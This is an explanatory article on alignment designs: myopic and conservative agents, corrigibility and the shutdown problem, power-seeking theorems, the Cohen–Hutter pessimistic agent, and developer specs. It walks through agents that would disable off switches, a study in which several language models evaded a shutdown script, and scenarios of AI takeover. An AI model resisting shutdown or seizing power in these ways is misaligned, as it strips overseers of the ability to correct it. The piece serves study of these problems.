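# Conservative and myopic AI: designs that keep humans in control without pursuing good outcomes

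## Why an AI that pursues outcomes may resist human control

Conservative AI and myopic AI are two kinds of design from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A conservative system avoids actions whose results are unfamiliar or uncertain, even if they look good on average. A myopic system ignores consequences beyond a fixed limit, such as the current step of a task. Both are types of control-preserving AI, which is meant to be useful while people stay able to direct, correct and stop it. Outcome-pursuing AI, by contrast, is meant to bring about good states of the world by its own judgement. Much of the case for control-preserving designs rests on the worry that an outcome-pursuing AI may have reason to resist the people in charge, even if nobody built it to be hostile.

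In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a large neural network, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error. Each piece of behaviour gets a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The principal is the person or body whose instructions and corrections the agent should accept.

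Most tasks take many steps, so the designer has to decide how much later rewards count. Designers usually do this with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, where a higher γ makes the agent more patient. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much, and so on. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever values the whole stream at 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ) when γ is below 1. This total is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

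People need to be able to correct such systems because rewards are hard to get right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that human raters rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be grabbing the ball. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking. People can fix it by stopping the system and changing the reward, as long as the system cannot interfere.

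### The instrumental argument

An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even an agent with no survival instinct would have reason to stay on as a means to fetching the coffee. Money, computing power and information are also useful for most goals, and so is keeping the goals one has. If programmers plan to give an agent a different goal, the agent will use its current goal to judge the future that would result, even if it knows they always meant it to have the other one. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general thesis its standard form, which is that some instrumental aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

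Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the clearest explanation of why an agent would tend to seek survival. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, the sum of the values it assigns to outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He draws those values at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A destroyed agent has only one prospect, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get that same prospect by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Extra options never lower the value of the best one available, and for some goals they raise it, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose survival. If a choice expanded the agent's set of prospects in every direction, a random agent would make that choice with probability 1, and acquiring all-purpose resources comes close to this case.

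Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had already proved related results for reinforcement learning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting reward functions. In a simple example, a very patient agent can end up permanently in any one of three states, one of which is shutdown. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With more possible end states, the share that favours shutdown shrinks further. They also conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the largest reward at the next step, regardless of the options beyond it.

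These proofs rest on strong assumptions. Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies in finite environments, and Tarsney assumes perfect maximisers with random goals. Turner and colleagues concede that real developers try to choose good goals. Tarsney adds that most real choices open some options and close others, so they often can't be ranked by the power they give an agent, and its choice can't be predicted that way. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

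Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing something would help with an agent's goals does not show that the agent will pursue it. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also objects to counting how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same method implies that most reward functions favour entering the network and staying there. A sophisticated agent would presumably treat being in the network much like being off. If so, the count reflects how someone chose to represent the states more than how an agent would behave.

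That objection seriously weakens the theorems as forecasts, but it does less to weaken the observation that an agent with a task has something to lose from being stopped. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the argument, claims only that direction without magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". This seems about right, and a designer can reasonably want to remove the incentive without believing that every agent would act on it.

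Tests on real models have not settled whether AIs that pursue outcomes will resist shutdown. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) evaded shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. Because the models had been told to finish the list, the original result is equally consistent with the instrumental argument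 and with confusion over the instructions, but the follow-up supports confusion. Thorstad also notes that the test used a single task in which no serious harm was at stake.

### Corrigibility as a formal problem

Corrigibility is the disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion, in which the agent must also not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve the programmers' power to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems. Corrigibility is appealing partly because it looks like a modest target. Nayebi (2026) calls it "universally neutral", in contrast to specifying all of human value.

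To get a problem small enough for mathematics, Soares and colleagues gave the agent a shutdown button and three moments in time. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions to work with: U_N, a possibly flawed first attempt at stating their goals, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine them into a single function U whose maximiser does the following:

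- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent the press;
- has no incentive to cause the press;
- builds other agents only insofar as those agents obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise maximises U_N.

An obvious design has the agent maximize the utility function U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does. The agent will then try to keep the button from being pressed if shutdown is worth too little to it, and try to get the button pressed if shutdown is worth too much, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that the programmers press it.

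A technique called utility indifference, due to Stuart Armstrong, tries to balance the two. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_S plus a correction when the button goes down. For a first action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where E stands for the expected value. With this term added, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses, and it will pay nothing to shift the odds.

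This correction fails in two ways. It compensates the agent for anything it loses if it is shut down, so the agent will not give up even a little value to make the machines it builds obey the button. The agent also chooses as though the button will never be pressed, which produces strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values this option at 10 and builds the arm, because it considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin landed heads. Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem, in their words, "wide-open".

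Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, later proved theorems that cover a wider class of agents, including ones that do not maximise expected utility. In his set-up, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. One result, which bears directly on myopia, is that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

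### An off-switch, worked through

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. People will shut it down after the current step with probability 0.5, after which it would earn nothing. It can disable the off switch, but it would lose the current step's reward.

The rewards from all later steps are worth γ/(1−γ) in total. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it gets 1 now and has a 50% chance of getting the later rewards, for a value of 1 + 0.5γ/(1−γ). If it disables the switch, it gets nothing now but is certain to get the later rewards, for a value of γ/(1−γ). Disabling the switch therefore has the higher value only when 0.5γ/(1−γ) exceeds 1, which happens when γ exceeds 2/3. The last column of the table covers a variant with a possible loss of 10.

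| γ | Leave the switch | Disable it | Disable it, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −9 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 50.5 | 99 | 89 |

The threshold depends on the situation as well as the agent. If disabling the switch reduces the agent's immediate reward by c and the chance of shutdown is p, the agent gains by disabling it once the discount factor γ exceeds c/(c+p). With p = 1/2, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/6. The agent leaves the switch alone for every positive c only if γ = 0. Even then, it would be indifferent if c were zero, and it would disable the switch if doing so brought a bonus within the same step. Myopia removes a reason to interfere with the switch but doesn't add a reason not to. A corrigible agent would leave the switch alone whatever the values of γ and c.

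A hard cut-off also has to be short to help. An agent that gives full weight to this step and the next three, and none to later steps, gets 2.5 from leaving the switch alone and 3 from disabling it, so it disables the switch. If it counts only this step and the next, it gets 1.5 from leaving the switch alone and 1 from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone.

Conservatism instead changes how the agent handles uncertainty about its environment. Suppose the agent has two credible world-models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions and gives reward. The first matches the example above. In the second, disabling the switch also causes an immediate, one-off loss of 10. With γ = 0.9, an agent that averages over the two models and gives the second a weight of 10% values disabling the switch at 9 − 1 = 8. This is well above the 5.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent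 disables it. If the agent instead judges each action by its worst credible result, it values disabling the switch at −1 and leaves it alone.

This protection can also fail if the agent is patient enough. The loss of 10 deters the worst-case agent only while γ is below 22/23, or about 0.957. At 0.99, the agent values the future enough to disable the switch and accept the loss. A loss of 10 at every later step would deter it at any γ. The protection also depends on which hypotheses the agent counts as credible. If we add a third credible world-model in which leaving the switch alone brings a loss of 20, then at γ = 0.9 the worst case is −14.5 for leaving it alone and −1 for disabling it, so the same cautious rule recommends disabling it.

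The example is easy because the designer wrote in the goal and the horizon by hand. The agent pursues exactly the reward in the formula, and setting γ to 0 makes it ignore future rewards. With a neural network, the designer sets the reward and discount factor used in training, but the trained network may pursue something else. Ngo and colleagues distinguish the training objective from the goals a policy learns. They describe a policy that earned reward by collecting keys and opening boxes with them, in an environment where keys were scarce. When it was moved to an environment where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting far more than it could use. They also expect learned goals to extend over longer periods than those in training, much as people who grow up wanting the approval of those around them can end up seeking it across generations. If they are right, training with γ = 0 does not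 guarantee a system that behaves like the top row of the table.

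## Two standards for solving the alignment problem

A trained network may pursue something other than its reward, and how much that matters depends on what the network is for. An outcome-pursuing AI needs the right goals from the start, because nobody may be able to fix them later. People can survive some mistakes in a control-preserving AI's goals, as long as it lets them find and fix the mistakes. Alignment researchers use both aims, good outcomes and human control, as standards for having solved the problem, so they often misunderstand each other.

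Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, named the ideal case of each. A "sovereign" AI aims for exactly what people would want on ideal reflection, so they could safely let it reshape the future even if they had no power to stop it. A "corrigible" AI, in this loose sense, has goals that aren't exactly right but somehow still doesn't take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) starts from this distinction and argues that developers should aim for something like the corrigible kind.

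### An AI that wants a good future

Yudkowsky's version of the outcome-pursuing standard is coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole and act where they agree. Programmers would need to specify the right process for finding human values, rather than list the values themselves.

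The classic case for demanding this much rests on two claims about superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost any mental task. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith reconstructs both. The first is that nobody will be able to contain or correct such an AI. Neither barriers nor rules such as "don't lie" will keep it from pursuing its long-term goals, and it won't let people change those goals. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AI that pursues slightly wrong goals hard enough will leave a future with almost nothing of value in it. If both claims hold, the AI's goals have to be right from the start. Carlsmith mostly grants the second claim for the sake of argument, but he doesn't grant that containment and correction are hopeless, and most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky follows from that.

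Yudkowsky doesn't recommend building a sovereign now. As Carlsmith understands them, he and his co-author Nate Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build it to fail.

There is also a moral reason to want an AI with good aims of its own. A perfectly obedient system would help its principal carry out a foolish or cruel plan. Carlsmith even says that an AI that escaped a human dictator might produce a better future than the dictator would.

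The researcher Steven Byrnes adds a strategic reason in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that one group has built AI that learns and thinks roughly as human brains do, and that other groups will probably have it within a year or two. He also assumes that attempts to pause development have failed and that a single out-of-control superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under those assumptions, he is interested in an AI only if it helps prevent that catastrophe. He would be glad if the first group safely used its system to cure cancer, but he would still want to know what the second group's system will do.

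Byrnes's technical idea is to borrow from human motivation. Sympathy Reward, as he calls it, makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes them feel good when they think the friend is pleased with them, and Byrnes argues that it grows into pride, honesty and respect for norms. He thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips to make them happy. Pride in being honest and helpful is supposed to keep the AI from doing this.

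Byrnes worries that the balance might not last. An AI that wanted both universal bliss and to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. He also thought for a long time about whether human decency depends on some small chance of getting caught, which an AI much more powerful than people wouldn't face. He tentatively thinks some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right set-up.

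Byrnes ranks corrigibility below this approach because he can't find a version of it that yields honest advice. An AI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. An AI modelled on ordinary helpfulness will also flatter, since few people find it helpful to be told repeatedly that they are wrong. In a reply to a commenter, he imagines a company that asks its superintelligence how to stop a rival from releasing a dangerous AI. If the company grades the plan on how it sounds, it will get a plan that sounds good. It can't grade the plan on results either, because if the plan fails, everyone will be dead before the company can penalize the AI.

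This is a strong argument against an AI that cares only about its grade, but a weaker one for letting an AI run things, and Byrnes doesn't draw that conclusion. He prefers a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the strategic situation and talks to people about their options. He expects that an AI that solved the problem autonomously would escape control and make itself a global dictator, with luck a benevolent one. The adviser would still have to care about the future enough to attend to what was important, but not so much that it took matters into its own hands. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem even worse.

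### An AI that people can keep correcting

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in 2017 that corrigibility is a broad target. A corrigible AI, in his sense, helps its user notice and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. Suppose the first version is slightly off and plays down faults that would be expensive to repair. If it still mostly wants its user to stay in control, it will help the user discover this flaw and build a successor without it. Christiano compared the acceptable designs to a basin of attraction, a range of starting points that all lead to the same place. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of a good future has no similar reason to help, because the correction would make things worse by its own standards.

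The argument works only if the system is corrigible enough at the start. A system that conceals the faults it most needs to reveal is outside the basin, and Christiano gave no measure of the basin's width. Corrigibility could also be lost from one generation to the next, as it would be with the agent Soares and colleagues describe, which would sacrifice nothing to keep its successors obedient. In Byrnes's dialogue between his pessimistic and optimistic sides, the pessimist calls the whole idea of a basin "wishful thinking". Carlsmith, however, relies on a modest version of it. The safe AIs he hopes for must be willing to help keep the next generation safe, even if they don't share all human values.

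In essays from 2018 and 2019, Rohin Shah asked the more basic question of whether an advanced AI needs goals at all. He pointed out that almost any behaviour is consistent with the theorems that often lead people to assume it does, on which a rational agent acts as though it maximises expected utility. Even for a robot that only twitches, one can write a utility function over complete histories that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. Predicting that an AI will resist shutdown requires the further assumption that it cares about some state of the world that shutdown would prevent. Developers might instead build systems that follow norms or do what their users would approve of.

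Shah accepted that this leaves human failings in place, and considered it the biggest downside of AI without goals. He replied that people who think idealised versions of themselves would choose better can decide to defer to those versions. That helps only if people are wise enough to defer, but an AI designed to pursue good outcomes also depends on fallible people, who have to choose its values or the process for finding them.

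Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems with Smith and others, tried in 2020 to say what corrigibility is good for. He called an AI non-obstructive if turning it on leaves people at least as able to get what they want, for every goal in some set S that they might turn out to have. Take a goal P in that set. Let V_P(on) be how well people would do by the standard of P if they pursued it with the AI running, and V_P(off) how well they would do without the AI. The condition is

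V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S.

Both values depend on what real people would manage to do, so an option the AI leaves open but nobody would find counts for little.

For example, suppose people might want any one of three futures, A, B or C, and would get 4 points out of 10 without AI, whichever they wanted. An AI that pursues A by its own judgement gives them 10 points if they want A and 0 if they want B or C. An AI that follows their lead gives them 7 in every case, so only the second AI is non-obstructive.

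If people are 60% sure that they want A, following their lead is also better on average, by 7 points to 6. If they are 90% sure, the AI that pursues A scores 9 on average, but non-obstruction still rules it out. The condition protects people from being wrong about their own values, but it sacrifices a better average outcome when they are probably right. An AI that always knew what people wanted, and adjusted as they changed, would meet the condition without being corrigible. Corrigibility lets an AI meet it without that knowledge. Somebody still has to choose the set S, so Armstrong's objection that caution itself depends on human values could still apply.

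### What would count as a solution

Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem is more demanding than merely keeping AI under control, but much less demanding than extrapolated volition. Carlsmith gives it four parts:

- **Safety:** people avoid a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up dominant with humans sidelined or dead.
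- **Benefits:** people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they choose to use them.
- **Creation:** people build superintelligent agents.
- **Elicitation:** people become able to get those agents to do their main useful work safely.

Safety and Benefits together are enough for what he calls victory. People could achieve both by "avoiding" the problem, which means never building superintelligent agents and relying instead on narrower AI or enhanced human thinking. They could also achieve both by "handling" the problem, which means building such agents but being able to use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or in very restrictive environments. Safety without Benefits is a "costly non-failure", which he thinks people should accept if necessary.

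These categories allow for restrained designs. Carlsmith lists agents with only short-term motives as one possible way to get the benefits of superintelligence without building the kind of agent that worries him. A conservative system that refused everything outside one narrow field could help people handle the problem, though it would not solve it in his sense.

He leaves several stricter demands out of the definition. It doesn't require what he calls safety at all scales, which means knowing how to progress safely to the most powerful agents possible. It also doesn't require people to keep up with developers who take no precautions, or to be secure from loss of control forever. He also drops "complete alignment", the requirement that AIs fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. A solution in his sense, he argues, would give people safe, superintelligent help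 with whatever remained. He thinks trying to settle the whole future in advance is a mistake.

The definition doesn't guarantee safety even in the near term. One developer could solve the problem while another developer's AI had already escaped human control and was about to take over. Carlsmith accepts this because he wants to keep the technical question separate from what people do with the answer. Byrnes considers a plan irrelevant if it does nothing about the other developer's AI. They disagree partly about what counts as alignment, and Byrnes's objection is not a claim that corrigible AI is unsafe in itself.

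Carlsmith also doesn't count it as loss of control if people freely hand power to AIs, even if the result is bad. But an AI with perfect long-term values would fail his Safety condition if it seized power against its designers' intentions, however good the future it created. A believer in sovereign AI could call the same takeover a success.

### Motives that apply to actions

Carlsmith argues that safety depends mainly on whether an AI is motivated to reject certain actions, and much less on whether it shares people's long-term goals. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that would be a lie, even if it predicts that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimise the number of lies in the world would tell one lie now to prevent the five.

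He wants AI to follow instructions in the same way. If people tell the system to shut down, it should do so, even though it will then never follow another instruction. An agent that tried to maximise its obedience over time would have a reason to resist shutdown. Even an AI that aims to empower a particular person can act against that person. A comment under Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 2* describes a superintelligence that wants someone to end up with power. Its best plan might be to first lock the person up somewhere safe and gather as much power as possible for itself.

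This approach still allows AI to work towards distant results, such as making money over ten years, which people will want some systems to do. In Carlsmith's picture, such a system pursues the money because following the instruction means doing so. It should give the same respect to the rest of the instruction, which might forbid it to break the law, resist shutdown or stop people from changing its orders. He compares the system to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it in that situation.

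The main attraction is tolerance for error. The fragility argument implies that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals will ruin nearly everything if it pursues them hard enough. Suppose instead that an AI has learned "schmonesty", Carlsmith's name for a concept close to honesty that gives the same answers in training but different answers in certain other cases. The difference is dangerous only if one of those cases comes up in practice and the AI then does something catastrophic. He compares this to an image classifier, which can be good at finding cats even if it misclassifies a doctored picture that would fool no human. He acknowledges that the required reliability is far higher when a failure could destroy the world.

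Carlsmith also says the approach could fail through the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, in which an AI that is motivated not to lie finds a way to take over without lying. This becomes more likely the more routes to power the AI has, so he wants people to limit its options as well as shape its motives. If people forbid more actions, the AI may just find one that nobody thought to forbid. Moral rules aren't necessarily safe either. An AI with a strict rule against causing harm might object to people having children, since every life contains some suffering.

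It is also hard to decide how much weight each prohibition should have. If the weight is too small, a large enough gain in power will outweigh it. If it is infinite, the AI may become obsessed with tiny chances that something it does will count as a lie. Carlsmith's best guess is that the weights have to be finite and balanced. But a big enough gain may still outweigh a finite prohibition, as it did for the most patient worst-case agent in the off-switch example. So he makes a good case that an AI's values need not be perfect, but leaves open how strong its inhibitions must be. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such motives could hold, but he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power when they have strange drives, and would want to stop relying on them as quickly as possible.

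### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took the control-preserving view furthest in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having any goals about the world. One part of it would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. The system would not settle on a favourite theory. It would give each theory T a probability based on the data D, and average their predictions:

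P(answer | question, D) = Σ_T P(answer | question, T) · P(T | D).

Besides helping with scientific research, the predictor could act as a guardrail on other AIs. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. Suppose the predictor gives 80% probability to a theory under which the action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and 20% to a theory under which the chance is 50%. Its estimate is the weighted average, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%. If the limit is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action, even though the chance of harm under the more probable theory is below the limit.

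This design doesn't depend on the AI's loyalty, because the predictor has no goals of its own that people could interfere with. That is an advantage over an agent that has goals and must be persuaded not to take power to achieve them. But people could turn the predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. They would also have to make sure that training produced an honest predictor rather than a system that chose its answers for their effects.

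The standards differ most sharply over what people keep for themselves, and over whether a benevolent takeover is a failure.

| | Outcome-pursuing AI | Control-preserving AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to do | Work out what a good future would be and bring it about | Do useful work, and accept correction and shutdown even at a cost to the task |
| What people keep | The choice of values, or of a process for finding them, before the AI takes over | The choice of goals, the power to change their minds, and the job of preventing disasters |
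| What counts as failure | Its idea of a good future is wrong, or it lets a preventable disaster happen | It takes power that people did not mean to give it, even if the results are good |

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's published aims are closer to the control-preserving standard. On 29 October 2026, the company released a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, but should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. The company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and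 users direct the work within the limits set by both.

The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on human oversight. Models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI had already come close to rejecting the outcome-pursuing standard outright that March, when *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and not one for models to pursue autonomously. The October rewrite doesn't seem to have changed this position, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them philosophically and practically similar. Neither position makes the models myopic, because OpenAI wants them to take account of the foreseeable consequences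 of what they do.

Anthropic's equivalent, a constitution for its Claude models, is more of a mixture. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as an account of the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, the company says it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. This approach partly resembles Byrnes's hope for an AI with good motives of its own.

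When good motives and human control conflict, however, Anthropic puts control first. In the version of Claude's constitution it released in January 2026, it asked Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over being ethical more broadly. Claude could object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic's reason was that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people would need to be able to fix them. This is close to the position of Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and helped write the constitution, as he mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

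Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. Anthropic also wrote the constitution only for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

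## Agents that assume the worst and ask a human

The worst-case agent in the off-switch example could still disable the switch if it was very patient, or if one of its world-models made leaving the switch alone look worse. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids both problems. It allows for the possibility that anything new will permanently ruin its prospects, and when all its options look bad, it lets a mentor decide. The mentor can be a human or a known-safe policy.

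### How the pessimistic agent decides

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and gives each one a weight, its probability of being true. After each step, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The models can depend on the whole history, so the agent doesn't have to assume that the world ever returns to an earlier state.

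To make a plan, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It values each policy by the worst of the models it has kept, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value:

π_β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π),

where M_β is the set of models it has kept and V_ν(π) is the discounted reward that policy π can expect if model ν is true.

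The agent then decides whether to follow this policy or ask the mentor. It has a second weighted list of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. It draws one world-model and one mentor hypothesis at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own policy by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 0 means that every policy might earn nothing.

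Here is an example with rounder numbers, which ignores the random margin. The agent is considering one action and has three world-models.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the action | Value of asking the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | −100 | 5 |

At β = 0.85, the agent keeps A and B, whose combined weight is 0.9. The worst value of the action is 8, which is better than 5, so the agent acts. At β = 0.95, it must also keep C, which lowers the worst value to −100, so it asks a human.

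An agent that averaged over the three models would value the action at 6 + 2.4 − 10 = −1.6, and would also prefer the mentor. At β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent is therefore more reckless than the averaging agent, because it ignores C. To protect people from an unlikely danger, β has to be high enough that the agent considers a model that predicts it.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event E is any set of histories that end with an action, such as all those in which the agent has just disabled its off switch. The theorem assumes that the agent's list contains every world-model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, that the true world is one of them, and that a computer could check whether E has happened within similar limits. Then, with probability at least

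1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. Here w(μ) is the weight that the agent gives the true world μ at the start, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. As β approaches 1, so does the probability.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Because the two make the same predictions until E happens, no evidence before then can lower the copy's weight relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the copy in its set. Any policy that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses a better policy or, if there isn't one, asks the mentor. Because the loss is permanent, it deters even a very patient agent. Causing E is therefore probably never a useful step towards anything the agent values, which removes the instrumental reason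 to disable the switch.

Designers can use the theorem without defining the catastrophe. For Cohen's example of E, "everyone is probably about to be dead", they would need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether that is so. But the theorem covers only actions that bring about E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E later is a different event, which may be too hard to compute. The mentor can also still cause E, so people have to trust the mentor not to. And the theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent guaranteed never to cause the first disaster of some kind may also never produce the first cure for a disease. Deciding which events to cover may still depend on human values.

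The performance theorem assumes that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and that the rewards people actually give stay above some small positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either, so the theorem doesn't rule out an extremely long period of learning from the mentor.

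The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will end up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. An agent that only imitated the mentor would keep choosing tails half the time.

### Safe enough and still useful

The safety theorem's formula shows roughly how high β has to be. The product c_E · w(μ) is the agent's initial weight on the zero-reward copy. Suppose this is one in a million, and the designers want at most a 1% chance that the agent causes E. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.000001, so β has to be at least 0.99999999. The agent must keep adding models until the omitted ones have a combined weight below one in 100 million, and a low enough reward prediction from any included model can rule out a plan.

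The designers could improve this by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with a high weight w(μ) on the truth. This doesn't increase c_E, because the copy fits the mentor's history just as well. More complicated events tend to have a smaller c_E and require a higher β.

Cohen raised the problem in the forum post that announced the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). He wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a value of β that people could confidently consider safe. It would need more observations before it started to act, and it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah put the worry more strongly in a comment, saying that the agent may end up always deferring to the mentor.

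The performance theorem rules this out for any fixed β below 1, since the probability of asking goes to zero. But suppose that, in the example, A, B and C disagree only about this one action. If the mentor takes it and nothing goes wrong, C loses its weight and the agent can use the action from then on. If the mentor never takes it, C keeps its weight of 0.1, and at β = 0.95 the agent will never try the action either. It will stop asking once it has learned to do what the mentor does, and then earn 5 forever when it could have had 8 or 10. For an agent whose purpose is to do things people can't, this is almost as bad as always deferring.

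Cohen and Hutter reply informally by asking how often people fail to notice a pattern that is 99% likely to be real given what they have seen. They answer, hesitantly, "very often". An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit all those patterns. This seems plausible, but it is much less clear how many useful patterns people overlook at a certainty of 0.99999999.

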